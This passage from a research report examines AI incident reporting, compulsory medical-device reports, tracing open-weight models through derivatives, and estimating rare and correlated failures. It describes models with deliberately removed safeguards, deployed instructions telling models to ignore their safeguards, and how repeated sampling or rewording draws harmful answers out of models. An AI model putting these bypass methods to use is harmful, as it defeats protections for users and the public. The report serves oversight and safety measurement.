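| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Rate | 60% | 33% |
| Full matches in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |

On these estimates, the number of bad responses rose by two thirds while the rate nearly halved. Someone who looked only at incidents would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous, even though each conversation had become safer. The totals are probably too high, because OpenAI measured its failure rates on especially challenging conversations and Mengesha and colleagues applied them to all relevant ones. They also assumed that other companies' chatbots failed as often as OpenAI's. Allowing for rough margins of error, they estimate about a 59 per cent chance that use grew while the failure rate fell, and about a 10 per cent chance that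 the rate rose and use did not fall.

The calculation was possible only because OpenAI hosts ChatGPT and chose to publish some figures. Mengesha and colleagues also tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, but concluded that the evidence in both cases was too weak to show a trend.

### What happens when reporting is compulsory?

Medical device reporting is a test of whether a legal duty to report incidents would produce better data. The US Food and Drug Administration's MAUDE database (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) holds reports that manufacturers, importers and institutions such as hospitals must file by law, along with voluntary reports from patients and doctors.

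Compulsory reporting can collect far more than the AI Incident Database does, as the case of the TruDi surgical navigation system shows. The database has entries for two strokes after sinus operations, which became public through lawsuits and news coverage. Reuters found at least 100 reports about TruDi in the regulator's records, and most of them would never have made the news.

Most AI devices have few reports or none. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched 823 AI devices with 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 of the reports and a blood-sugar monitor for 275, together 63 per cent of the total. Their manufacturers may report more carefully, or more people may use them, so these products aren't necessarily worse than others.

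Babic and colleagues say that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98 per cent of the reports, compared with about 85 per cent for devices without AI. Their own breakdown by product code, the regulator's label for a type of device, contradicts the first figure. The four largest codes account for 776 reports, or 82 per cent, and four devices can't have more reports than the four largest codes combined. The reports are concentrated in a few devices, but the evidence that they are more concentrated than reports for devices without AI is weak.

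The reports also lack basic information, and more often than reports on other devices do.

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% (65% by the study's own counts) | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Location matters for AI because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients. Manufacturers sometimes tried and failed to get more details. In one case, the owner of a blood-sugar monitor refused to go through the problem with the company's staff, so the company had too little information to investigate.

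Even a complete report may not show what the AI did. Only two of the 943 reports recorded a death, and both described the death as unrelated to the device. In another case, a heart-scan service missed a problem and the patient later needed urgent care. The company reported an injury, then found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports on AI devices. AI may have contributed to the problem in 108 of them, and another 148 contained too little information to tell.

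A low number of reports isn't reassuring either. Babic and colleagues describe a patient-monitoring platform with only two reports, both about emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people. Nobody was seriously harmed, but a repeat could kill someone. Manufacturers can also combine some malfunctions in a single summary report, so there can be fewer reports than events.

Recalls give an independent check on what MAUDE misses. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looked for 903 AI devices in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries, and 826 appeared in neither. By August 2024, manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903, and 29 of those had no matching report in MAUDE. In some of these 29 cases, the manufacturer may have found the fault before it affected anyone. Other devices may have reports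 under a name the search didn't match. But a regulator who waited for a matching report before acting would have had none for two thirds of the recalled devices.

### What a duty to report can and can't fix

A legal duty to report largely removes a database's dependence on news coverage. An unremarkable malfunction in a small hospital can enter MAUDE without attracting the interest of a journalist, volunteer or editor. The reports also identify the product and its manufacturer, which 64 per cent of the summer's titles in the AI Incident Database do not. Because the law sets a deadline, a report should arrive within weeks of the company learning about the problem, although the company may learn about it late.

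Access to the reports is improving too. In March 2026 the FDA launched AEMS, a system that was due to replace MAUDE by the end of May and publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out that the launch didn't change what companies have to submit, so outsiders will see reports sooner but with the same fields left blank.

Better enforcement could fill in some of the missing dates and locations. It would help less with the exposure problem, because MAUDE doesn't record how many people use each device. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a study of a medical procedure that doesn't involve AI, couldn't calculate complication rates from MAUDE for the same reason.

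The hardest defect to fix is that some failures don't show up in any single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that gives a patient an 80 per cent chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the program may still be right, since one in five such patients should be. If it gives the same 80 per cent to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, the program is clearly wrong. But each of the 70 healthy patients has seen only one prediction, which could have been wrong by chance, so no doctor has a malfunction to report. The fault shows only when someone compares many results with what happened to the patients, as with the hospital program that missed more tumours on newer scanners, and a duty to report individual events doesn't require anyone to make that comparison.

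New reporting laws may give the public less information than MAUDE does. Mengesha and colleagues note that serious-incident reports under the EU's AI Act will go to different authorities, and that nobody has to combine or publish them. The California and New York frontier AI laws don't require public disclosure of incident reports either. Most small systems fall outside all these laws, so their failures will reach a public database only if someone notices them and a journalist or volunteer reports them.

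## Can anyone trace a model from its developer to its users?

Nobody can currently trace a downloadable model all the way from its developer to its users. Model hubs keep good records of downloads, but a file usually can't be traced once it reaches someone's computer. If a model turns out to have a fault, models derived from it may share that fault. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that hostile prompts designed on a parent model work better against its derivatives than prompts designed on an unrelated model. To warn the people affected, a developer would need to know which derivatives exist and who runs them.

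### One model, six links

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of models whose safeguards were deliberately removed, includes one unusually well-documented chain from a developer to the projects that use its model. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral-Small-24B, which has 24 billion parameters. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, then commissioned an independent developer to make a version that rarely refuses requests. Other Hugging Face users published 73 repackaged copies of this version in formats suited to home computers. On GitHub, a code-sharing site, 10a Labs found 77 projects that use either the model or Venice's hosted service, including coding assistants, security tools and at least one clone of a chatbot for criminals.

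| Link | What record exists | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Model card, licence, download log | Anyone can read the card and a 30-day download count; the hub holds the full log |
| Fine-tuning | Training data and settings, perhaps a note of the parent model | The person who did it; others see only what that person publishes |
| Quantisation | File format, perhaps the name of the source model | Anyone, if the repackager publishes the file |
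| Republication | A new page with its own download count | Anyone can read the page; each hub holds only its own log |
| Installation | The file itself, perhaps local logs | The machine's owner |
| Product | Code or a contract that names the model | Anyone, if the code is public; otherwise the company and perhaps its supplier |

No single record covers the whole chain. Mistral can look up pages that name its model as a parent and read their recent download counts, but it can't see who downloaded the copies or why. The 77 projects include both software that runs the model itself and software that sends requests to Venice, so the count doesn't show how many people installed the file.

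Public code reveals a lot about which applications use which models. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) counted 169,314 applications on GitHub whose code loads models from Hugging Face. A company that builds the same models into a closed product leaves no such public record, which is one reason parents couldn't tell what was inside a talking toy.

The conditions attached to a model can also be lost between its developer and its users. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the licences of 1.6 million models with those of 140,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5 per cent of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developers dropped the model's restrictions by releasing their work under more permissive terms. Someone who builds on such an application may never learn that the original developer had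 prohibited certain uses.

### What download records show

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest measurement of the early links in the chain from developer to user. The researchers, some of whom work for Hugging Face, analysed the company's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025, which outsiders can't normally get. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models had 2.2 billion downloads in total.

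To study where models came from, Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most-downloaded models of each week, 2,875 in all, and paid trained annotators to record details such as size, training method and parent model. These models account for about half of all downloads but only 0.3 per cent of the 851,000 models. The researchers had no hand-checked record of parentage for the rest.

Three groups that mostly repackage other developers' models in more convenient formats accounted for over 22 per cent of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent for DeepSeek. Among the most popular models, quantised versions' share of downloads rose from 3.8 per cent in 2024 to 12.2 per cent in 2025.

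Most downloads are of small models. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters, about a twentieth of the size of the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples. The average reached 20.8 billion because a few enormous models pulled it up. Many small models on the hub sort text or recognise images and are not chatbots.

Longpre and colleagues accept that a download is at best a proxy for use. Some software automatically downloads an old model whenever programmers test their code, even if nobody uses the model. To reduce this effect, several of their analyses count a download only if the model was less than a year old. Undercounting is harder to correct. A company might download a file once, then share it internally or serve a million customers with it, and the hub would record a single download.

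The logs also cover only models that were still public when the researchers collected the data. If Hugging Face had removed a model for being dangerous, the logs would omit its downloads, which are the ones a regulator would most want to see.

There is no neutral way to credit downloads of a derivative model. When someone downloads a compressed copy of Meta's Llama, researchers can count the download for the repackager, to show who supplied the file, or for Meta, to show which developer's model may have passed on its faults. Longpre and colleagues use both methods in different analyses.

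### Models with their safeguards removed

10a Labs studied a narrower part of the supply but traced it further, into applications. It searched Hugging Face for terms that publishers use to advertise models without safeguards, and reviewed everything published by 15 prolific accounts. The search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and produced 17,727 pages. 10a Labs used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them and discarded 30 per cent as irrelevant. The remaining pages included 3,471 original models and 8,164 repackaged copies.

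That is an average of 2.4 copies per original, but the copies are unevenly spread. One account's 192 originals led to roughly 1,800 copies by other people. Without that account, the average would be about 1.9.

Three accounts published 52 per cent of the copies, and the largest published 36 per cent. Only 24 per cent of the accounts that produced originals also published copies, so removing safeguards and repackaging the results are mostly separate activities. Some repackagers may not look at what they convert. The third-largest account had processed more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and only 364 of them appear in 10a Labs' count.

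10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used one of these models, recommended one or had one as the default. It classed 411 of them (25 per cent) as explicitly malicious, for example because they were designed for hacking or fraud, and the rest as ambiguous. One family of models, Dolphin, powered 30 per cent of the applications.

The error rate of these figures is unknown, which is a large weakness. A language model classified everything in a single pass, and nobody checked a sample by hand. Even an expert would struggle to tell a malicious hacking tool from one that a security professional might use, so the 25 per cent figure is less reliable than the count of copies. The figures also count pages rather than models, and one model can have several pages.

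Publishing an application doesn't show that anyone uses it. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks, for an average of around seven each. Some may have no users apart from their developers. But the search missed private code, other hubs and any model whose publisher didn't advertise the missing safeguards, such as a derivative that had lost some of its refusals by accident during ordinary fine-tuning.

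Models can remain available after the account that published them is gone. The second-largest of the three repackagers disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 copies it had published, after 10a Labs had collected its data. According to 10a Labs, copies of those models remain elsewhere.

### Machines that anyone can reach

The internet scan by SentinelLABS and Censys gives a rare view of models after installation. Over 293 days it recorded 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 machines. It could find only machines whose owners had opened Ollama to outside connections, deliberately or not.

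Far fewer machines were available at any one time. More than a third appeared only once. About 23,000, or 13 per cent, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for three quarters of all sightings. Some of the machines that appeared briefly may be the same computer under a new internet address, since the addresses of home connections often change.

The machines were spread over 130 countries but ran much the same software. The three most common model families were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, in that order, whether the researchers counted machines, sightings or days. One 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, was on 48 per cent of the machines.

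When the researchers queried each machine for its capabilities, 48 per cent advertised tool use, the ability to call other software. This doesn't show that an owner had connected any software to the model. If an owner has, a stranger who reaches the machine might be able to read files or run programs through it, which SentinelLABS considers the most serious risk in its data.

A machine can be reachable without being misused. It could be a student's forgotten experiment or a company's internal assistant. SentinelLABS explains how criminals could use such machines to write spam at the owner's expense, but the scan did not look at the requests the machines received. It found at least 201 machines, about 0.1 per cent of the total, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could read only some machines' instructions.

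Finding a machine also doesn't necessarily reveal its owner. Depending on the method, the researchers could not classify the network behind 16 to 19 per cent of the machines. The networks they could classify often belonged to telephone or internet companies with millions of customers. Such a company could identify the customer, but a security researcher usually can't. Outsiders don't even have an address for the laptops and office servers that aren't exposed to the internet.

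### Model cards and declared parents

The simplest tracing tool is the model card, the page on which a developer describes a model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card. About 75 per cent of the models had some safety information, and 21 per cent had an acceptable-use policy. The safety figure comes from a keyword search, so a card could count without reporting any tests. Many offered only general warnings.

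Less popular models probably do worse. In the audit of small derivatives described earlier, only 147 of 1,298 pages documented anything about safety, although the two studies measured this differently. Lack of time seems to be a bigger obstacle to documentation than secrecy. Of the developers Ajibode and colleagues asked, 64 per cent said deadlines often or always kept them from documenting a model fully, while 10 per cent said the same about the parent model's confidentiality.

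Hugging Face also lets publishers name a model's parent in a separate field that software can read. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that filling it in is optional and nobody verifies the answer. *TensorDex* (2026) checked all 2,751,212 model pages on the site in March 2026 and found that only 25.8 per cent named a model family. Even among the most-downloaded fifth, 54.3 per cent named none. Some of these gaps are legitimate, because a model trained from scratch has no parent. Entries can also be wrong, since people often copy them from other pages.

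The text of a card sometimes identifies a parent that isn't recorded elsewhere. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a program that takes the first model named in a card to be the parent. It was right for 54.2 per cent of 2,055 derivatives. All of those had a known parent, however, so the program would probably do worse on pages without one, where a regulator would need it most.

Good documentation can make a model's ancestry look alarming. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced 409 models, datasets and other ingredients behind Olmo 3 Instruct, an unusually open model, in chains up to eight steps long. It found only 17 for another model, DR Tulu. A short list may mean that a model is simple or that its developers, or their suppliers, documented less.

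Ajibode and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who build software with them. Only 28 per cent of the publishers and 31 per cent of the software builders had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Most people invited did not reply, and those who care about documentation may have been more likely to respond, so the true figures could be lower. To verify a parent model, respondents mostly relied on the hub's own labels, published papers and the developer's reputation. Only 24 per cent of publishers and 15 per cent of software builders inspected the model directly. When they suspected a flaw in a parent model, both groups were more likely to test their own model's behaviour than to work out systematically what depended on the parent.

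### Bills of materials

Software companies already use bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a product's components. When someone finds a security hole in a component, a company can search its lists to see which products contain it. An AI bill of materials similarly records a model's parent model, training data, licence and known limitations.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested whether such lists could be produced from what Hugging Face pages already contain. They ran an automatic generator on 97,940 models, nearly all of those with more than 100 downloads. The generator scores each list out of 100. For each of five categories, it calculates

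category score = (fields filled in ÷ fields available) × category weight

and then adds the scores together and deducts up to a quarter or so for missing essentials. The average was 54.3, and no list scored above 68.7.

Even a score of 54 overstates how complete the lists are, because 20 of the available points are for basic fields, such as a serial number and a version, that every list had. The part that describes the model itself, including its limitations and ethical risks, was only 19.5 per cent complete on average. Training datasets appeared in 39 per cent of lists, and 211 of the 97,940 lists had a meaningful description of the model.

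A generator can't supply what the developer never wrote down, and it will copy a false statement about a model's parent. Erfan and colleagues describe newer tools that create a list during training and sign it digitally, which makes later tampering detectable. Such a list would be much better evidence, but it would exist only when developers chose to use the tool, and someone who wanted to hide a model's origin would not use it.

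### Testing whether one model descends from another

Fingerprinting doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, because it compares the models themselves. A typical method takes parameters from the same positions in two models, treats them as two long lists of numbers, a and b, and calculates their similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

A result of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and independently trained models score close to 0. Fine-tuning usually changes each parameter only slightly, so a derivative's parameters stay close to its parent's.

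Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads only 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model's 15 GB. In one check, a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) presents a comparison that also works between models of different sizes and designs. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the change in a model's parameters matches the change in its answers.

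All three need the model files. If a model is hidden inside a product, an investigator may only be able to question it and compare its answers with those of possible parent models, as *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) does. A developer can also plant a secret before release, such as a phrase that triggers a particular answer, and check for it later. *KinGuard* (2026) tested how well several of these planted marks survive.

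| Method | What the tester needs | Test result | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling parameters (Bin Adil and Aamir) | Both models' files | Found all 13 true parents; no false matches in 107 | Distillation |
| Spanner (Ritch) | Both models' files | Found 58 of 60 related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate | Distillation |
| Parameters and answers (Shang and colleagues) | Both models' files | Found 97 to 99% of Llama and Qwen derivatives; 1 to 2% false positives | Low-quality distillation, heavy pruning |
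| Questions only (*Model Provenance Testing*) | Access to both models | Found 80 to 90% of derivatives; 90 to 95% of its matches were right | Probably unrelated models that behave alike |
| Planted marks (*KinGuard*) | A mark added before release | The new mark survived merging almost perfectly | Ordinary fine-tuning or merging erases some older marks |

Distillation, a common way to make small models, is the main gap because a model trained on another's answers doesn't inherit the other model's parameters. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by cutting down the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and then training the result at length by distillation. Ritch's method gave this pair a distance of 1.565, where about 1.571 means the models are unrelated. A fingerprint should link the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on Alibaba's Qwen to Qwen, but not to R1, the much larger model whose answers it learned from.

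Shang and colleagues tried to overcome this by distilling the suspect model back into the suspected parent's design before comparing them. In tests on image classifiers, this identified 76 per cent of the best distilled copies but only 36 per cent of the worst. The best copies were 65 per cent accurate and the worst 49 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the original, so hiding the connection made the copies considerably worse. It isn't clear that the same would hold for language models.

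Other modifications are less of a problem than they used to be. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that extensive fine-tuning weakened two older parameter-based fingerprints but barely affected the paper's own fingerprint. Fingerprints can also help correct records of which model was derived from which. Ritch found several models on Hugging Face whose stated parents were probably wrong, and a mislabelled pair in the benchmark used to test the method.

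False matches matter more as the number of comparisons grows. Bin Adil and Aamir found none in 107 comparisons, but the true rate could still be nearly 3 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, comparing 1,000 unrelated models with all 37 possible parents in their reference collection would produce about 370 false matches. Because an accusation of copying can damage a company, Bin Adil and Aamir set their tool to report an uncertain result instead of guessing.

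There was no agreed test to settle a dispute in July 2025 over whether one company's model was derived from another's. An anonymous group reported a similarity of 0.927 between a model from the Chinese company Huawei and one from Alibaba, on a measure where unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was a derivative. The group's analysis then disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could repeat it.

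A fingerprint identifies related model files, so it may help an investigator establish which model is inside a seized laptop or a purchased toy. It can't find the other laptops and toys that contain the same model or identify their users.

### Scattered use, concentrated supply

Most model downloads come from a few sources. According to Longpre and colleagues, ten accounts supplied about 53 per cent of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Three repackagers published half the copies of models without safeguards, and three model families were the most common on the machines that SentinelLABS scanned. SentinelLABS describes a "governance inversion", in which responsibility for running the models is spread over thousands of homes and offices that all depend on a handful of developers.

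This makes faults spread further. If Q4_K_M had a security flaw, about 84,000 of the scanned machines could have it. But concentration also means that a few organisations could improve a lot at once. The developer of a popular model can guess which compressed format most people will use and test that version before release. In the tests described earlier, Q4_K_M changed refusal rates by less than 3 points, while two other popular 4-bit methods sometimes did far more damage. The popularity of Q4_K_M is therefore fairly good news, although people probably chose it for its speed and memory use.

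Repackagers could help by keeping the parent model's name, licence and warnings attached to every copy. They could also run a short safety test on each compressed version. This would be easier for an automated service that converts thousands of models than for each of its users.

Hugging Face can see the most because it holds the download logs, and it could check models' declared parents at little computing cost. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters with one another takes about 17 hours and $30 of computing, not counting the time to download them. At the same cost per model, processing the 97,940 models in Erfan and colleagues' study would cost about $2,900. Whether a hub should have a legal duty to run these checks is a separate question.

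Libraries that install models with a single command may have even more influence over what people run. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43 per cent of the applications that 10a Labs found, while 14 per cent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. 10a Labs attributes Dolphin's popularity mainly to its place in Ollama's library. The number of new applications began to rise in mid-2025, months before the number of new models without safeguards jumped in November. The timing suggests that a library's choice of models matters more than the total number in existence, though it doesn't prove that easy installation caused the rise.

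These organisations have less control over models that people have already downloaded. A hub can correct a page or withdraw a file only for future visitors. If it became much stricter, it might also lose users to a less strict hub and no longer see what they download. In the Venice example, Hugging Face could add a warning to all 73 copies in an afternoon. It could perhaps email the people who had downloaded them while logged in, but it would not know which of those people still ran the model, or in what product.

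## How many failures occur before anyone notices a pattern?

An AI system that fails once in 100,000 uses fails about 100 times a day if people use it 10 million times a day. If one company hosts the system, its staff could in principle see every failure. If the system runs on thousands of separate machines, most owners will see one failure or none, and a single failure looks like bad luck. A fault in a small system can therefore cause hundreds of failures before anyone has enough evidence to investigate.

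### What a clean test leaves open

The expected number of failures is easy to calculate:

expected failures = uses × failure rate

It is much harder to measure a low failure rate before release. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures. A system that fails 0.1 per cent of the time would pass all 3,000 about one time in twenty, so the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below 0.1 per cent. The shortcut for this calculation is the rule of three:

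highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests without a failure

At 10 million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 10,000 failures a day. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 1 in 100,000, the developer would need 300,000 tests without a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes direct testing as a prohibitively expensive way to tell 99.9 per cent reliability from 99.999 per cent. According to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), models with similar scores on ordinary benchmarks can differ by a factor of ten or more in how many failures to expect in use.

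Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a repair worked. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. The original and fine-tuned models each typically made no mistakes in 2,000 attempts. The rule of three then gives both failure rates the same upper bound, 0.15 per cent, so the test doesn't show whether the fine-tuning helped. Establishing that it did took a few hundred thousand attempts in total.

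The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use and that the tester recognises every failure. The second assumption is probably the weakest, because small changes in wording can greatly change the failure rate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes and estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about 1 in 8 million. They then tried 25 ordinary rewordings, and the estimate for the worst one was 28 per cent.

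A model can also give different answers to the same wording. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and compared the results from one answer per request with those from 10,000 answers per request.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully in one attempt | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
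| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column may be too high because another model judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 safe answers would have a 63 per cent chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000. But the gap between the columns is large for every model, and someone who tests each request once will miss most of it.

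### A hundred failures among a thousand deployers

Suppose 1,000 companies each use the same downloaded model 10,000 times a month, and it fails once in 100,000 uses. Together they have about 100 failures a month, but each company averages only 0.1. In a typical month, about 905 companies have no failures, 90 have one, and 5 have two or more. After a year, about a third of the companies have had at least two, but by then there have been about 1,200 failures in total.

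A central body could combine these cases if companies reported them. The number it receives depends on three things:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

If companies report 1 per cent of failures, the central body gets about one report a month on average, and none in more than a third of months.

Suppose its analysts start to investigate after three similar reports. The average number of failures by then is

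failures before an investigation = reports needed ÷ share reported = 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300

This takes about three months on average, but there is a 6 per cent chance that the analysts will still have fewer than three reports after six months and about 600 failures. The average number of failures before the third report does not depend on the number of users or the failure rate. If twice as many people used the model, the third report would arrive in half the time, but after the same number of failures. Raising the share reported to 10 per cent would cut the average from 300 failures to 30.

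The 1 per cent figure is invented. The true share is unknown for most AI systems, though gaps in existing databases suggest it is often low. The example also assumes the failures are spread evenly across companies. If an unusual kind of document triggers the fault and only ten companies handle such documents, each would see about ten failures a month and could notice the pattern without help.

A single provider hosting the model for all 1,000 companies would have three failures on its servers within about a day, but it would have to recognise them among 10 million outputs a month. If an automated check caught every failure but wrongly flagged one good output in 1,000, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms alongside the 100 real ones. Sorting through them would be laborious, but the evidence would all be in one place.

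### Finding a pattern in voluntary reports

Drug regulators have a similar problem. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects voluntarily, and nobody knows what share of cases they report. Researchers most often look for patterns in these reports using disproportionality analysis, according to *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024). Researchers using this method check whether one kind of problem makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product.

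The same method could work for AI. For example, a database might hold 2,000 reports about medical transcription tools, 40 of them about a product called Tool X.

| | Wrong drug name | Other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool X | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| All other tools | 98 | 1,862 | 1,960 |

Wrong drug names account for 20 per cent of the reports about Tool X and 5 per cent of the reports about other tools. Dividing one share by the other gives the proportional reporting ratio:

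(8 ÷ 40) ÷ (98 ÷ 1,960) = 4

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual conditions for a signal: a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports of the problem, and a chi-square of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts differ from what chance alone would produce, and here it is about 14.7. Tool X meets all three conditions, so someone should read the eight reports.

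This method doesn't require anyone to know how often people use Tool X. If its users reported every kind of problem twice as often, the table would show 16 wrong drug names in 80 reports, and the ratio would still be 4. For the same reason, the ratio doesn't measure risk. It shows that wrong drug names make up a large part of the reports about Tool X, which could be because the tool has few other problems. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using such ratios to compare the safety of different drugs.

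Publicity can create a false signal. Suppose Tool X had 2 wrong drug names in 34 reports, about the same share as other tools. A news story about one of the errors then prompts six more users to report wrong drug names. The total is now 8 in 40, as in the table, although the tool hasn't changed. Publicity about a competitor can also hide a real signal. If users of a notorious rival filed 120 more reports of wrong drug names, adding them to the second row would lower the ratio for Tool X to 1.9, just below the threshold.

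For these reasons, Cutroneo and colleagues treat the calculation as a first screening and want experts to review the individual reports before anyone draws conclusions. Some researchers also require several statistical measures to agree. *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists*, a study of heart and kidney drugs, accepted a signal only if four measures agreed.

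The reports must name the product. If three quarters of the reports about Tool X left out its name, analysts could attribute only two wrong drug names to it, too few for a signal. Most of the recent titles in the AI Incident Database don't name the product. The reports must also describe similar problems in similar terms. Drug regulators use a shared medical dictionary, but AI has no standard way to classify incidents, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out. If one hospital files an error under "transcription" and another files the same error under "patient safety", a computer may not connect them.

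Reports about a single system can also show that it harms some groups more than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the people who use the system or are subject to its decisions. Suppose people over 50 make up 20 per cent of the applicants a CV-ranking tool assesses but 35 per cent of those who complain about it. Their share of complainants is 1.75 times their share of applicants. If they make at most 1.25 times as many complaints per case of harm as applicants in general, the tool must harm them at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as the average applicant.

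Dai and colleagues repeat the test as each report arrives, with a correction to limit false alarms. In vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, the test identified groups already known to fare worse, using a fraction of the data that originally revealed the problem. But the analyst has to know who the applicants are and make a reasonable guess about differences in reporting.

### When many products share one flaw

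Disproportionality analysis can miss failures shared by products that run on the same model. If every transcription tool in the database ran on the same base model and made the same mistake equally often, each tool's ratio would be about 1 and none would stand out. Analysts would have to group the reports by base model and compare that model with others, which they can do only if the base model is named in the reports or a separate register.

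A shared flaw doesn't change the average number of failures, but it makes the worst month much worse. Suppose each of n deployers has a probability p of a serious failure in any month, and the correlation between any two deployers is ρ. The variance of the number affected is

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

If each of 1,000 deployers has a 1 per cent chance of failure each month, an average of 10 are affected a month, whatever the correlation. If their failures are independent, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 3, so a month with more than 20 affected deployers is rare. With a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 32. With a correlation of 1, all 1,000 deployers fail together in one month out of 100, on average, and none fail in the other 99. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) warned of such systemic failures if almost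 all language systems came to depend on one or a few models.

Even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with 13 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. The agreement was higher for models with the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they had little else in common.

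Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline and on which models and questions the researchers include. Kim, Garg and their co-authors also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the employers had picked applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the difference may not all be harm from correlated errors.

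Correlated errors also weaken automated checks. In the same study, models grading other models' answers overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company or with the same architecture, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. A deployer who uses one version of Llama to check another may miss the failures they share.

People need to find a shared flaw only once. Suppose users report 1 per cent of failures, and it takes three reports to identify a flaw. If 50 products each have a different rare flaw, finding all 50 takes about 15,000 failures, or 300 per flaw. If the products instead share one flaw from their base model, about 300 failures across all of them are enough to find it, provided someone knows that they share a model. Anyone who learns what triggers the flaw can then test the other products directly. Testing is necessary because fine-tuning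 may have removed the flaw from some products or made it worse in others.

### Can developers forecast rare failures?

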